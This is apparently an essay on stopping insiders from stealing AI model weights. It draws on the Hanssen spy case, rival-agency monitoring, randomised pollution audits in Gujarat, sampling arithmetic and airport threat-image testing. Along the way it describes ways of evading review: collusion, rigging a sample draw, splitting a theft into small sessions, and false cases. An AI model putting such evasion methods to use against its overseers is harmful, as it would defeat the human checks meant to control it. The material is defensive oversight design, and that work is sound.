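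The handover can compensate for it. Before starting, the incoming pair could reinvestigate some of the alerts their predecessors closed and review every use of break-glass access. The lab can arrange the rota so that neither newcomer worked on those cases the week before. If both newcomers check carefully and the logs are complete, the two conspirators would have to recruit both of them, so collusion would take four people instead of two.

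The newcomers might find alerts that someone closed without giving a reason, or an account that should have lost its access months ago. They could also compare the system's settings with the lab's policy. A check like this might have revealed the shortened log retention at Ubiquiti. Newcomers would probably not have caught Peter Williams at Trenchant, because his thefts left no unfinished work for a successor to find.

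Compulsory leave is also hard for a small team to cover. If each of the eight members takes two weeks a year and only one is away at a time, the team is a person short for 16 weeks. If only three of them can interpret the logs of the system that stores the weights, then for six weeks a year only two of those three are at work, and if one falls ill the other works unchecked. With only two such people, one would work unchecked for at least four weeks every year.

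The lab could train more people, but each of them might then need access to the system. That would create more potential thieves and, under a recusal rule based on access, more people who cannot investigate a theft. It would help to let successors read the logs but not change anything, and to leave repairs to the specialists.

Even a good rota requires some trust in whoever draws it up. That person could pair two friends at a convenient moment, or excuse somebody from leave because of an urgent project. Someone outside the team could draw the pairs by lot instead, so that conspirators could not plan around a known date. The internal auditors could receive a list of all exceptions, as in the American guidance.

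Successors are a harder problem because they are colleagues of the people they replace. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), Kerviel had an extensive network of personal contacts, particularly among support and control staff. A replacement who finds something odd in a friend's work will probably phone the friend before reporting it. In a team of eight, each successor will also have their own work taken over by a colleague, and may go easy on others in the hope of similar treatment. The lab could borrow a reviewer from another department for each handover, but that reviewer would know less about what normal work looks like.

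## Rival services: the FBI, the CIA and the search for Robert Hanssen

A colleague who takes over a friend's work may go easy on the friend, but a rival has less reason to. So perhaps two rival organisations could check each other, with nobody above them. This is a form of mutual monitoring, and the United States had something close to it during the Cold War. The CIA recruited spies abroad, the FBI hunted foreign spies at home, and each service knew many of the other's secrets. If either employed a mole (a spy working for the enemy), its rival had good reason to point it out.

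Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. The main public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the unclassified summary of a 674-page secret report.

### What Hanssen could see

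Hanssen spent most of his career in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spies. While still on a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet cases and identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. He then managed the New York office's counterintelligence database. In November 1979 he offered his services to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency, and in 1985 to the KGB.

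At headquarters, Hanssen first worked in a unit that justified the FBI's intelligence budget to Congress, so he saw material from the whole Intelligence Division. He then joined the Soviet Analytical Unit, which had access to information about the FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union. He returned to that unit as a supervisor in 1987 and later told the inspector general's team that its access had made the job "overwhelmingly attractive".

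In 1990 the FBI made Hanssen an inspector's aide, and he travelled to field offices to help rate their performance. He gave inspection reports to the KGB, along with documents he took from those offices. Giving checkers access to more secrets is a drawback of any arrangement in which teams check each other.

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where nobody evaluated his work for six years. From his computer there, he searched the FBI's electronic case files for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system logged these searches, but the FBI didn't review such logs unless somebody had alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought he was very likely to be caught.

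### Did the FBI set Hanssen to hunt for himself?

According to a popular story, the FBI ordered Hanssen in 1987 to find out who had betrayed Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, two KGB officers who had secretly worked for the FBI. Hanssen had betrayed them himself, and so had Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow.

The inspector general describes three FBI studies from those years and doesn't mention Hanssen taking part in any of them. A six-person task force reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Another team reviewed old allegations in chronological order, had reached only the 1960s by late 1988, and gave up the next summer. A third study examined more than 50 compromised operations and suggested in November 1988 that a mole in the CIA was the more likely explanation. Hanssen may have contributed to one of the later studies, since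 he was back in the Soviet Analytical Unit by then. The classified report may include more detail.

Hanssen gave the KGB material about the search for moles. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001), the sworn statement of the FBI agent in charge of the case, lists the contents of a package that Hanssen left under a footbridge in July 1988. The package included a top secret FBI review of allegations that Soviet intelligence had penetrated American agencies. The review identified the Soviet sources who had made the allegations. In 1999 Hanssen also came across documents from the FBI's search for the mole who turned out to be him. The FBI had meant to keep the investigation out of its electronic files, but staff had uploaded many of the documents by mistake. Within a day he knew the name of the CIA officer under suspicion.

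### How the FBI settled on Brian Kelley

That officer was Brian Kelley, one of the CIA's best spy catchers. He had uncovered the lead that pointed to Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Hanssen, who worked at the FBI, warned the Russians before the bureau could catch Bloch in the act. But Kelley said in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the investigation and that the mole hunters "eliminated everybody but me".

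Investigators secretly searched Kelley's house and found a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia, where the FBI had seen Russian agents. The map showed Kelley's jogging routes, but the investigators thought the marks showed where he left documents. Kelley lived a tenth of a mile from the park, and Hanssen had lived even closer.

The FBI also gave Kelley a lie-detector test on a pretext, and he passed. It then sent an agent to his door posing as a Russian who offered to help him escape, and Kelley reported the visit the next day. According to Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators took both the passed test and the report as signs of a brilliant spy.

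If nine in ten innocent officers would pass the lie-detector test but only half of all spies would, a pass should multiply the odds of guilt by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the investigators would also have treated a failure as evidence of guilt, they could have skipped the test, because neither result would have counted in Kelley's favor.

The FBI had internal warnings. In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, urged his superiors to look for a mole in the bureau, and says they told him they were 99.9% sure there was none. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying for Russia, had told his debriefers that they might want to look at Hanssen. CBS News also reported that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley was telling the truth.

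David Szady, who ran the investigation, rejected the charge that the FBI had refused to look for the spy among its own employees and called it an insult. He said the leads kept pointing to the CIA. The inspector general agreed that choosing Kelley as the lead suspect was understandable at first, but found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search.

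The CIA accused Kelley too, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011), although a rival service should at least have defended its own officer. The agency suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*.

### What the services kept from each other

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and the CIA lost nearly all their important Soviet sources, and for the rest of the decade the FBI failed to work with the CIA to find out why. The CIA held back too, and senators who investigated the Ames case criticised the agency for taking years to involve the FBI properly. In 1994 Congress required agencies to tell the FBI immediately if they suspected that secrets had reached a foreign power.

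The FBI and CIA formed a joint team in 1991. Its 1993 report listed 40 CIA employees, including Ames, who had had access to the lost Soviet operations, but it had no comparable list for the FBI. Such a list would have been difficult to compile, because the FBI's records were so poor that the 1987 task force couldn't tell which employees had known about Martynov and Motorin. The access rule that might have caught Peter Williams at Trenchant also depends on records of who had access.

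After Ames's arrest, a presidential directive put a senior FBI agent in charge of espionage investigations at the CIA (Sulick, Webb and Kelton, *The Fourth Man*, 2023). The CIA had no comparable post inside the FBI. The FBI also told the CIA members of the joint team little about investigations outside the CIA, including the Pitts case. By then the arrangement was closer to the FBI auditing the CIA than to the two services monitoring each other.

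The Justice Department was supposed to oversee both, but it depended on what the FBI chose to report. The FBI sent it a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a major spy and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts about this, which the report didn't mention, but they expected the department to decline the case for lack of evidence.

### What identified Hanssen

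The decisive evidence came from Moscow, where the FBI offered money for information that it hoped would convict Kelley and obtained the KGB's file on the mole. The FBI paid $7 million, according to Penguin Random House's page for *Spy*, a book by the historian David Wise.

The file contained a recording of a phone call between the mole and a KGB officer in August 1986. The voice wasn't Kelley's, so the investigators most convinced of his guilt suggested that he had used an intermediary. Then somebody recognised Hanssen, and two analysts who had worked with him for at least five years confirmed the identification. An examiner also found his fingerprints on a plastic bag that the mole had used to wrap a package. The FBI gave Hanssen a job at headquarters so that it could watch him, and arrested him on February 18, 2001.

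Once agents had Hanssen's name, they audited his searches of the case files and found further evidence against him in the old logs. A CIA reviewer with access to those logs could have found the same searches in the late 1990s without suspecting anyone in particular. The two rival services' mole hunt instead depended on buying a file from a Russian.

### The 21 recommendations and what was left in 2007

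In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI had relied on trust and urged it to rely on deterrence and detection. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found significant progress on most of the 21 recommendations but important gaps.

| Aim of the recommendations | Main proposals | Position in September 2007 |
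|---|---|---|
| Detecting moles in the FBI (2) | A permanent unit that does nothing else; a senior post in the FBI's espionage section for an officer from the CIA or another intelligence agency | The FBI had only just agreed to both in full; it had asked the CIA for a candidate |
| Working with the Justice Department (2) | Prosecutors join espionage cases early; lawyers check the facts in wiretap applications | Largely in place, though lawyers sometimes still had to fight for information |
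| Handling human sources (3) | Recruit more sources who might know of moles; restrict what staff learn about sources and what sources learn in return | Better guidance, but new controls on source information were still in development |
| Internal security (10) | A central store of reports about employees; financial disclosure; random lie-detector tests; audits of computer use | No working central store; background checks uneven; case files still open to misuse |
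| Management (4) | Closer supervision of espionage cases and of staff on loan; recusal rules for possible suspects | New procedures in place |

The post for an outsider mattered most for mutual monitoring because it would have given the CIA someone inside the section that investigates FBI employees. The FBI had earlier accepted a CIA officer as a special assistant, but the officer ended up doing little more than observing. The FBI told reporters it would carry out the remaining measures but gave no date, according to Fox News' *FBI still vulnerable to moles 6 years after Robert Hanssen arrest*.

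The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst who passed documents about the Philippines to current and former officials there, had meanwhile tested the reforms. In November 2004 a colleague noticed search results for the words "Philippines" and "corruption" on his screen and reported it the same day. The security officer doubted that anything was wrong, since anyone walking past could see the screen, and didn't check the log. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, an immigration agency's questions about Aragoncillo reached the FBI's Security Division in March 2005, but officials treated the matter as ordinary misconduct. The case moved quickly once someone audited his searches that summer. His colleague had monitored him well, but she could report what she saw only to that one security officer.

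### Rival armies

Rulers who fear a coup have tried the same idea with soldiers, creating a palace guard or a heavily armed police force outside the army's command. This practice is called counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin collected data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 for *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army. But she found no good evidence that counterbalancing reduced the number of attempts, and it could provoke new ones, because regular officers resented the rival force.

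Causation is hard to establish here because a ruler who already expects a coup is more likely to create such a force. The results still make sense, because plotters need other armed units to join them or stand aside, and a force with its own commanders and privileges has more reason to resist.

A coup is also hard to miss, whereas a rival service has to discover a spy before it can act. The findings therefore apply best to an open seizure of power at a lab, such as a few administrators trying to lock everyone else out of its systems, and less well to secret theft. The resentment is relevant to both, and a security team that feels insulted by its reviewers may hide even harmless mistakes from them.

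### When rivals will report each other

Rivals can also agree, perhaps without saying so, to leave each other alone. Suppose two teams could each report four real faults in the other's work every year. A team gains one point of credit with management for each fault it reports and loses three for each fault reported against it. If both report everything, each ends the year with 4 − 12 = −8 points. If both keep quiet, each ends with zero. One team could gain four points by reporting while the other kept quiet, but the other would retaliate the next year. The fixed pairs in Abbink's bribery game kept up a corrupt bargain in much the same way.

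If each report earned four points instead of one, both teams would end the year with 16 − 12 = 4 points, and honest reporting would earn more than the truce. But the teams would be tempted to report trivial or invented faults, so somebody independent has to confirm the findings. Careless accusations should also carry a penalty, but a modest one, or nobody will report a suspicion that might be wrong. The FBI investigators had much to gain from catching a mole and seem to have lost little by accusing Kelley. Szady told CBS News that he wouldn't have done anything differently.

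The teams also need separate bosses and budgets. A shared boss can order both to drop an embarrassing matter, or cut the budget of whichever team finds too much. Each team needs to see the other's original records, not summaries.

Even so, rivals may look only for faults on the other side. Before naming a suspect, a reviewer could guard against this by asking whether the same evidence would fit somebody on their own team. Kelley's access to the Bloch case would have looked much less damning if investigators had listed the FBI employees who also knew about it.

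### Three teams in one lab

Suppose an AI lab has a security team, an internal audit team that checks whether the company follows its own rules, and safety staff who test its models. All three need privileged access for some of their work. Audit reviews what security does with that access, safety reviews audit, and security reviews safety. As with Hurwicz's three guards in a circle, no team is at the top. The circle makes a truce harder to enforce than between two teams, because security doesn't review audit and so can't punish it for a harsh report by writing one in return.

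If the security team takes 200 privileged actions a week and each needs five minutes of attention, audit's share of the work is about 17 hours a week, or about half of one person's job. Skill is the harder problem, because a safety researcher may know a lot about models but very little about server permissions, and would need training to notice that something was wrong.

Suppose a security engineer copies the weights under cover of a false emergency. An honest auditor would question the break-glass access, but if the auditor is an accomplice and closes the case, the safety reviewer has to notice the theft. A reviewer who sees only the auditor's note, "emergency confirmed", will probably accept it, so the collusion threshold is two. If the reviewer sees the original log and asks the on-call engineer what broke that night, the threshold rises to three, assuming the security team can't change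 the stored log.

The reviewers should be able to read the logs but not download them, because Hanssen used inspections to steal documents. Security may also come to see safety researchers as the most likely leakers and investigate no one else, so after a serious theft, someone outside all three teams should list the people who had access.

All three teams would normally answer to the same chief executive, who could tell them to stop looking. Audit could report to a committee of the board instead, though the board may not want bad news either. The lab would still be trusting the board and whoever runs the log store. It would also be trusting employees to report problems, though staff in every team may own shares in the company and lose money if a scandal becomes public.

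### When two labs tested each other

Two competing companies have less of this problem. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they made up facts.

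The labs had separate bosses and budgets, and each had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models. But they tested only how released models behaved, and did not examine each other's employees, security teams, audit logs or unreleased models. Each lab also controlled what the other could access. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken the terms of service, though it said access for safety testing could continue.

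Letting a rival lab check a lab's security team would be a much bigger step. An administrator's logs can reveal what a lab is building and where its defences are weak, so few labs would show them to a competitor.

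## Random assignment and re-checking: pollution auditors in Gujarat

Two teams can agree to leave each other alone only if each knows who will check it next. A lottery can keep them from knowing by choosing both the checker and which of the checker's findings a second person will inspect. Economists tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and measured how often the auditors reported false figures.

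Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996. Each year, every plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm. The firm visited three times, measured what came out of the chimneys and waste pipes, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid its auditor, although the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. The scheme also already included a form of rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

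The regulator, the auditors and the plants all said that the audit system produced unreliable information, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (around $850). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

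### The new rules

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then independently repeated, or back-checked, a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which visits the colleges would repeat.

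In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

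### False reports and real pollution

The clearest figures are for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

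Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, but back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, and the gap was about as large as in the whole sample. This is evidence against Glaucon's view that choosing good guardians is enough, because the same firms reported differently when only their incentives changed.

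The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were real, since the same plants had records of violations.

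Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it took or threatened such steps in more than 70% of cases where an inspection found pollution above ten times the limit.

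### Which change did the work?

The researchers tested the new rules as one package, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the back-checks. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the money and file the same report. If plants still chose their auditors, the business an auditor could win by being known as lenient would work against the back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to do the work.

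The evidence for the bonus is better because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But eligibility for the bonus was not random, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed to the jump.

A second experiment suggests that more checking is not enough by itself. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how recently retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants. Those plants received about 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more warnings, but the estimated reduction in their pollution was only about half that of the audit reform and could be due to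 chance. The researchers suspect that inspections have a weak effect because any serious penalty is still several steps away, and that the regulator may already have known which plants polluted most.

### Indonesian roads and Brazilian mayors

Randomised audits have also reduced theft of public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with government funds. Before work began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of each finished road to estimate its true cost. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the share of spending that was missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, even though many people considered the audit agency corrupt.

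Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which are suspicious but don't prove theft. People also shifted to what the auditors did not examine. The auditors weren't checking who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken thinks this was probably another form of corruption, though he could not rule out that relatives were more reliable workers.

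Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited than in those facing their first audit. A past audit also made police or court action over corruption 20% more likely. The corruption figures come from the auditors' own counts of irregularities, with no independent check like the engineers' samples in Indonesia, so mayors who had learned to hide corruption better would also look more honest. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it.

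Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which Brazil's audit office told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for audit a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of their purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

### The arithmetic of sampling

A Brazilian mayor's average chance of being audited was 1.3% in any one lottery. But the audit office held many lotteries, so the chance over a whole term was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state. Small chances of being checked add up in the same way for someone who must break the rules repeatedly.

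Suppose a lab reviews a random share q of the sessions in which someone uses privileged access, and a culprit needs n of these sessions to carry out their plan. Each session goes unreviewed with probability 1 − q, so all n go unreviewed with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that the lab reviews at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 10% and n is 6, this is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%.

A reviewer may look straight at the theft and see ordinary maintenance. If a reviewer recognises a guilty session only half the time, q is in effect 5% instead of 10%:

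| Sessions the culprit needs | Chance that the lab draws at least one (q = 10%) | Chance that a reviewer also recognises one (half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 47% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice the theft. If one reviewer handles every session and has a 50% chance of understanding this kind of theft, even 60 sessions give only about a 50% chance of discovery. Several reviewers with different training would be better.

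In the earlier example based on Hurwicz's argument, theft was worthwhile for an administrator only if the chance of discovery was below 40%. If the theft takes six sessions, the lab could deter it by reviewing 10% of sessions with perfect reviewers, but would have to review about 17% if reviewers noticed theft only half the time. With those same imperfect reviewers, the lab would have to review 80% of sessions to deter a theft that takes just one. Random review therefore works well against repeated abuses, such as regularly reading a colleague's messages, but badly against someone who copies a model's weights once.

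A lab can respond by reviewing all of the most dangerous sessions, such as break-glass access and large transfers out of the system that stores the weights, and sampling the rest. The culprit would then try to make the theft look like the sessions that are only sampled, for instance by copying the file in small pieces. That takes more sessions, which raises the chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

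Reviewing fewer sessions also leaves more time for each, which can raise the chance of catching a theft. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 minutes a week for 200 sessions. The reviewer could spend five minutes on each, but might catch a well-disguised theft only 5% of the time. Spending half an hour on each of 33 randomly chosen sessions would cover about 17% of them. If the reviewer catches the theft in 60% of these longer reviews, the overall chance is about 10%, twice as high. These detection rates are invented, and a lab would have to measure its own, perhaps by planting violations to see how many its reviewers notice.

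### Who draws the lottery

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers made the random draw that assigned auditors to plants. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues suggested that the regulator could make the draw in Microsoft Excel, which is cheap but requires trusting whoever runs the spreadsheet. Suppose a security manager uses a spreadsheet to pick 10% of the week's sessions for review and wants to hide six of their own. A fair draw misses all six 53% of the time. The manager can redraw until none of the six appears, which takes about two attempts on average, and the reviewers will see a sample that looks random.

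According to J-PAL, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors since March 2015, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose the assignments. This still requires some trust in whoever maintains the software. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require a "random assignment method". The one-sentence clause that requires it doesn't explain who makes the draw or how anyone could check it. Brazil holds its audit lotteries in public, alongside the national lottery.

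A lab can make its draw checkable even if nobody outside sees the sessions. At the end of each week, it would number that week's sessions, freeze the list, and send a fingerprint of the list to an outsider, such as its accountants. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about the sessions, but it commits the lab to that list.

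The lab would then wait for a random number it can't control, such as the next national lottery result. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a "randomness beacon" that publishes a new random number every minute.) A rule written down beforehand would use that number to choose the sample. For example, a computer could combine the lottery result with each session's number, calculate a fingerprint of each combination, sort the fingerprints, and choose the first 20 sessions. Anyone with the frozen list could repeat the calculation and get the same 20 sessions.

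The order of these steps is essential. If the lottery result came out before the lab froze the list, a dishonest manager could renumber the sessions to keep certain ones from being reviewed. If the staff knew the result before they did the week's work, a thief could wait for a session that nobody would review.

The security team and the internal auditors could also produce the random number themselves. Each would choose a secret number and give the other team that number's fingerprint. Then both would reveal their numbers and add them together. Because each team would have to commit to its number before seeing the other's, rigging the draw would take both of them. A team that saw the other's number first and disliked the total could refuse to reveal its own, so the lab would need a rule that any refusal leads to a review of every session.

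### Reviewing the insider-risk team's own searches

An insider-risk team spends much of its time searching other people's messages and files. A dishonest member could use this access to spy on a rival, find out whether anyone suspects them, or look for secrets to sell. Re-checking even a small random sample of searches would probably have eventually turned up one of Robert Hanssen's searches for himself in the FBI's case files, and a search for one's own address is easy to recognise as suspicious.

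Suppose the team makes 200 searches a week and must give a case number and a reason for each. A public draw selects 20. A reviewer from outside the team checks whether the case existed before the search, who opened it, and whether the person searched for was connected to it. The reviewer would normally see the search terms and the reason but not the messages returned, because showing those would expose employees' private messages to even more people.

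This would catch a search with no case behind it. It would work much less well against an analyst who first opens a false case that names a colleague and gives a plausible suspicion. The reviewer would have to ask where the suspicion came from, but some honest cases also begin with a tip that nobody else heard. Several weakly supported cases by the same analyst would be more suspicious than one, so reviewers should record their findings about each analyst.

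The lab could copy most of the Gujarat package here. It could draw each reviewer at random from a pool of, say, six people in the legal, finance and internal audit departments, and pay for the work from a budget that the head of security doesn't control. A second person would back-check 20% of the reviews. If one of the six were the analyst's accomplice and the analyst could choose the reviewer, a search picked for review would reach an honest person only through the back-check, 20% of the time. With random assignment, it would do so about 87% of the time. A bonus for accuracy is riskier, because reviewers might learn to predict the back-checker's opinion instead of forming their own.

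Random review doesn't raise the collusion threshold for a single act, though. An analyst who makes one forbidden search needs no accomplice and has a 90% chance that it won't be selected for review. Random review does make repeated forbidden searches riskier, and it makes accomplices less useful because the analyst can't know in advance whom to recruit.

The lab still has to trust the people who re-check the reviews. Duflo and colleagues warn that the Gujarat results might weaken over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They also argue that a regulator should not make back-checks very rare and rely on heavy penalties to compensate, because an auditor would then have fewer people to bribe and more to gain from each bribe. Back-checking a fifth of the audits cost only about $180 per plant per year, so doing fewer would have saved little money. At a lab, the larger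 danger is probably that re-checkers will be reluctant to embarrass a colleague, which is also a problem with rotation. Back-checkers who don't know what the first reviewer decided would at least have to form their own opinion.

The lab must also trust that the list is complete. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants. They could still measure the effect on pollution because their final survey covered all the plants in the study. An insider-risk analyst might likewise avoid the official search tool and read messages directly from the mail server, or shorten how long the system keeps its records, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti. The lab can number every search in sequence, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap, and compare the list with the mail server's own record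 of who opened what. Both measures fail if the same person can edit both records, so a copy of the log has to be kept where the team can't reach it.

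## Planted test threats: airport X-ray screening and the theory of paying monitors

A log that nobody can alter only helps if somebody reads it carefully, which is hard to keep up when nearly every entry is innocent. Suppose one privileged session in 10,000 is a theft. A reviewer who always reports "nothing" without opening a single session is right 99.99% of the time. Back-checks would rarely expose this reviewer, because the second inspector would nearly always find nothing either. Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because more than half the plants exceeded the particulate limit, so auditors who invented clean readings were often wrong.

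Sometimes a monitor who skips inspections is caught by chance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former TSA Employee Indicted for Filing False Inspection Reports* (2006), a grand jury indicted Robert Wilson, who had inspected Atlanta's airport for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs American airport screening. Prosecutors alleged that he had filed at least eight false reports in about three months and had claimed to inspect gates that were closed for construction. He was presumed innocent. If the allegations were true, the closed gates worked as an accidental test, because no honest inspector could have reported inspecting them. An employer can also set such tests on purpose, by planting something for the monitor to find.

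### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images they examine. One version projects a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Another shows a ready-made image of a whole bag with a weapon inside, which can look more realistic but works only if the screener can't see which bags enter the machine. A screener who spots a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records each hit and miss under the screener's login.

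The idea of planting test threats is older than airport screening. Broadbent, quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, wrote in 1964 about similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Experiments have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so airports hope that fictional threats will keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance.

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and a maximum share of test images, but kept the detailed requirements secret so that nobody could use them to get around security. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as worded in January 2020, forbids giving screeners any sign that a test is coming. It also requires a system administrator, restricted access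 to the controls, and regular checks of the settings by national authorities. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* (2025) lists the images approved for use, so an airport can't simply load easy ones.

American managers must review the scores every month and send screeners who fall below a secret target for retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. But nearly 14% of airports sent no scores to the national database in the 2013 fiscal year. Some new X-ray machines couldn't run the test software, and some airports with older machines didn't submit their results by hand. GAO recommended collecting complete data and has since marked that recommendation as implemented.

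The best evidence on what the scores mean comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed how 728 screeners at one European airport responded to 1.2 million test images between 2015 and 2019. The software added a test image to about 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of these, a lower share than of the test images. But screeners who did well on the images also tended to do well on the real items. An image score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which for an average screener means a detection rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%.

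It takes many images to measure a screener's skill reliably. In the airport's earlier years, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and that took 214 images on average. The scores became less informative as screeners improved, because almost everybody did well and the differences between them shrank. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the images.

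This evidence comes from one airport, and an earlier study found a link between scores on the images and scores on tests with real items in one data set but not in another. Screeners at another airport thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A screener who learns that a suspicious object isn't a test may also assume that the bag is safe, when the object could be a bomb.

In April 2006, a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button, but the software failed to indicate that the image was a test. Staff searched the bags for a device that didn't exist, according to Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006). Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, AviationPros reported in *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. Despite the disruption, treating the image as real was the right response when nobody could confirm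 that it was a test.

### Rahman's till

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) works out how strong a monitor's incentive to look has to be. He proposes a contract that gives the monitor reason to make an effort and report honestly, even when nobody else can see what the monitor saw.

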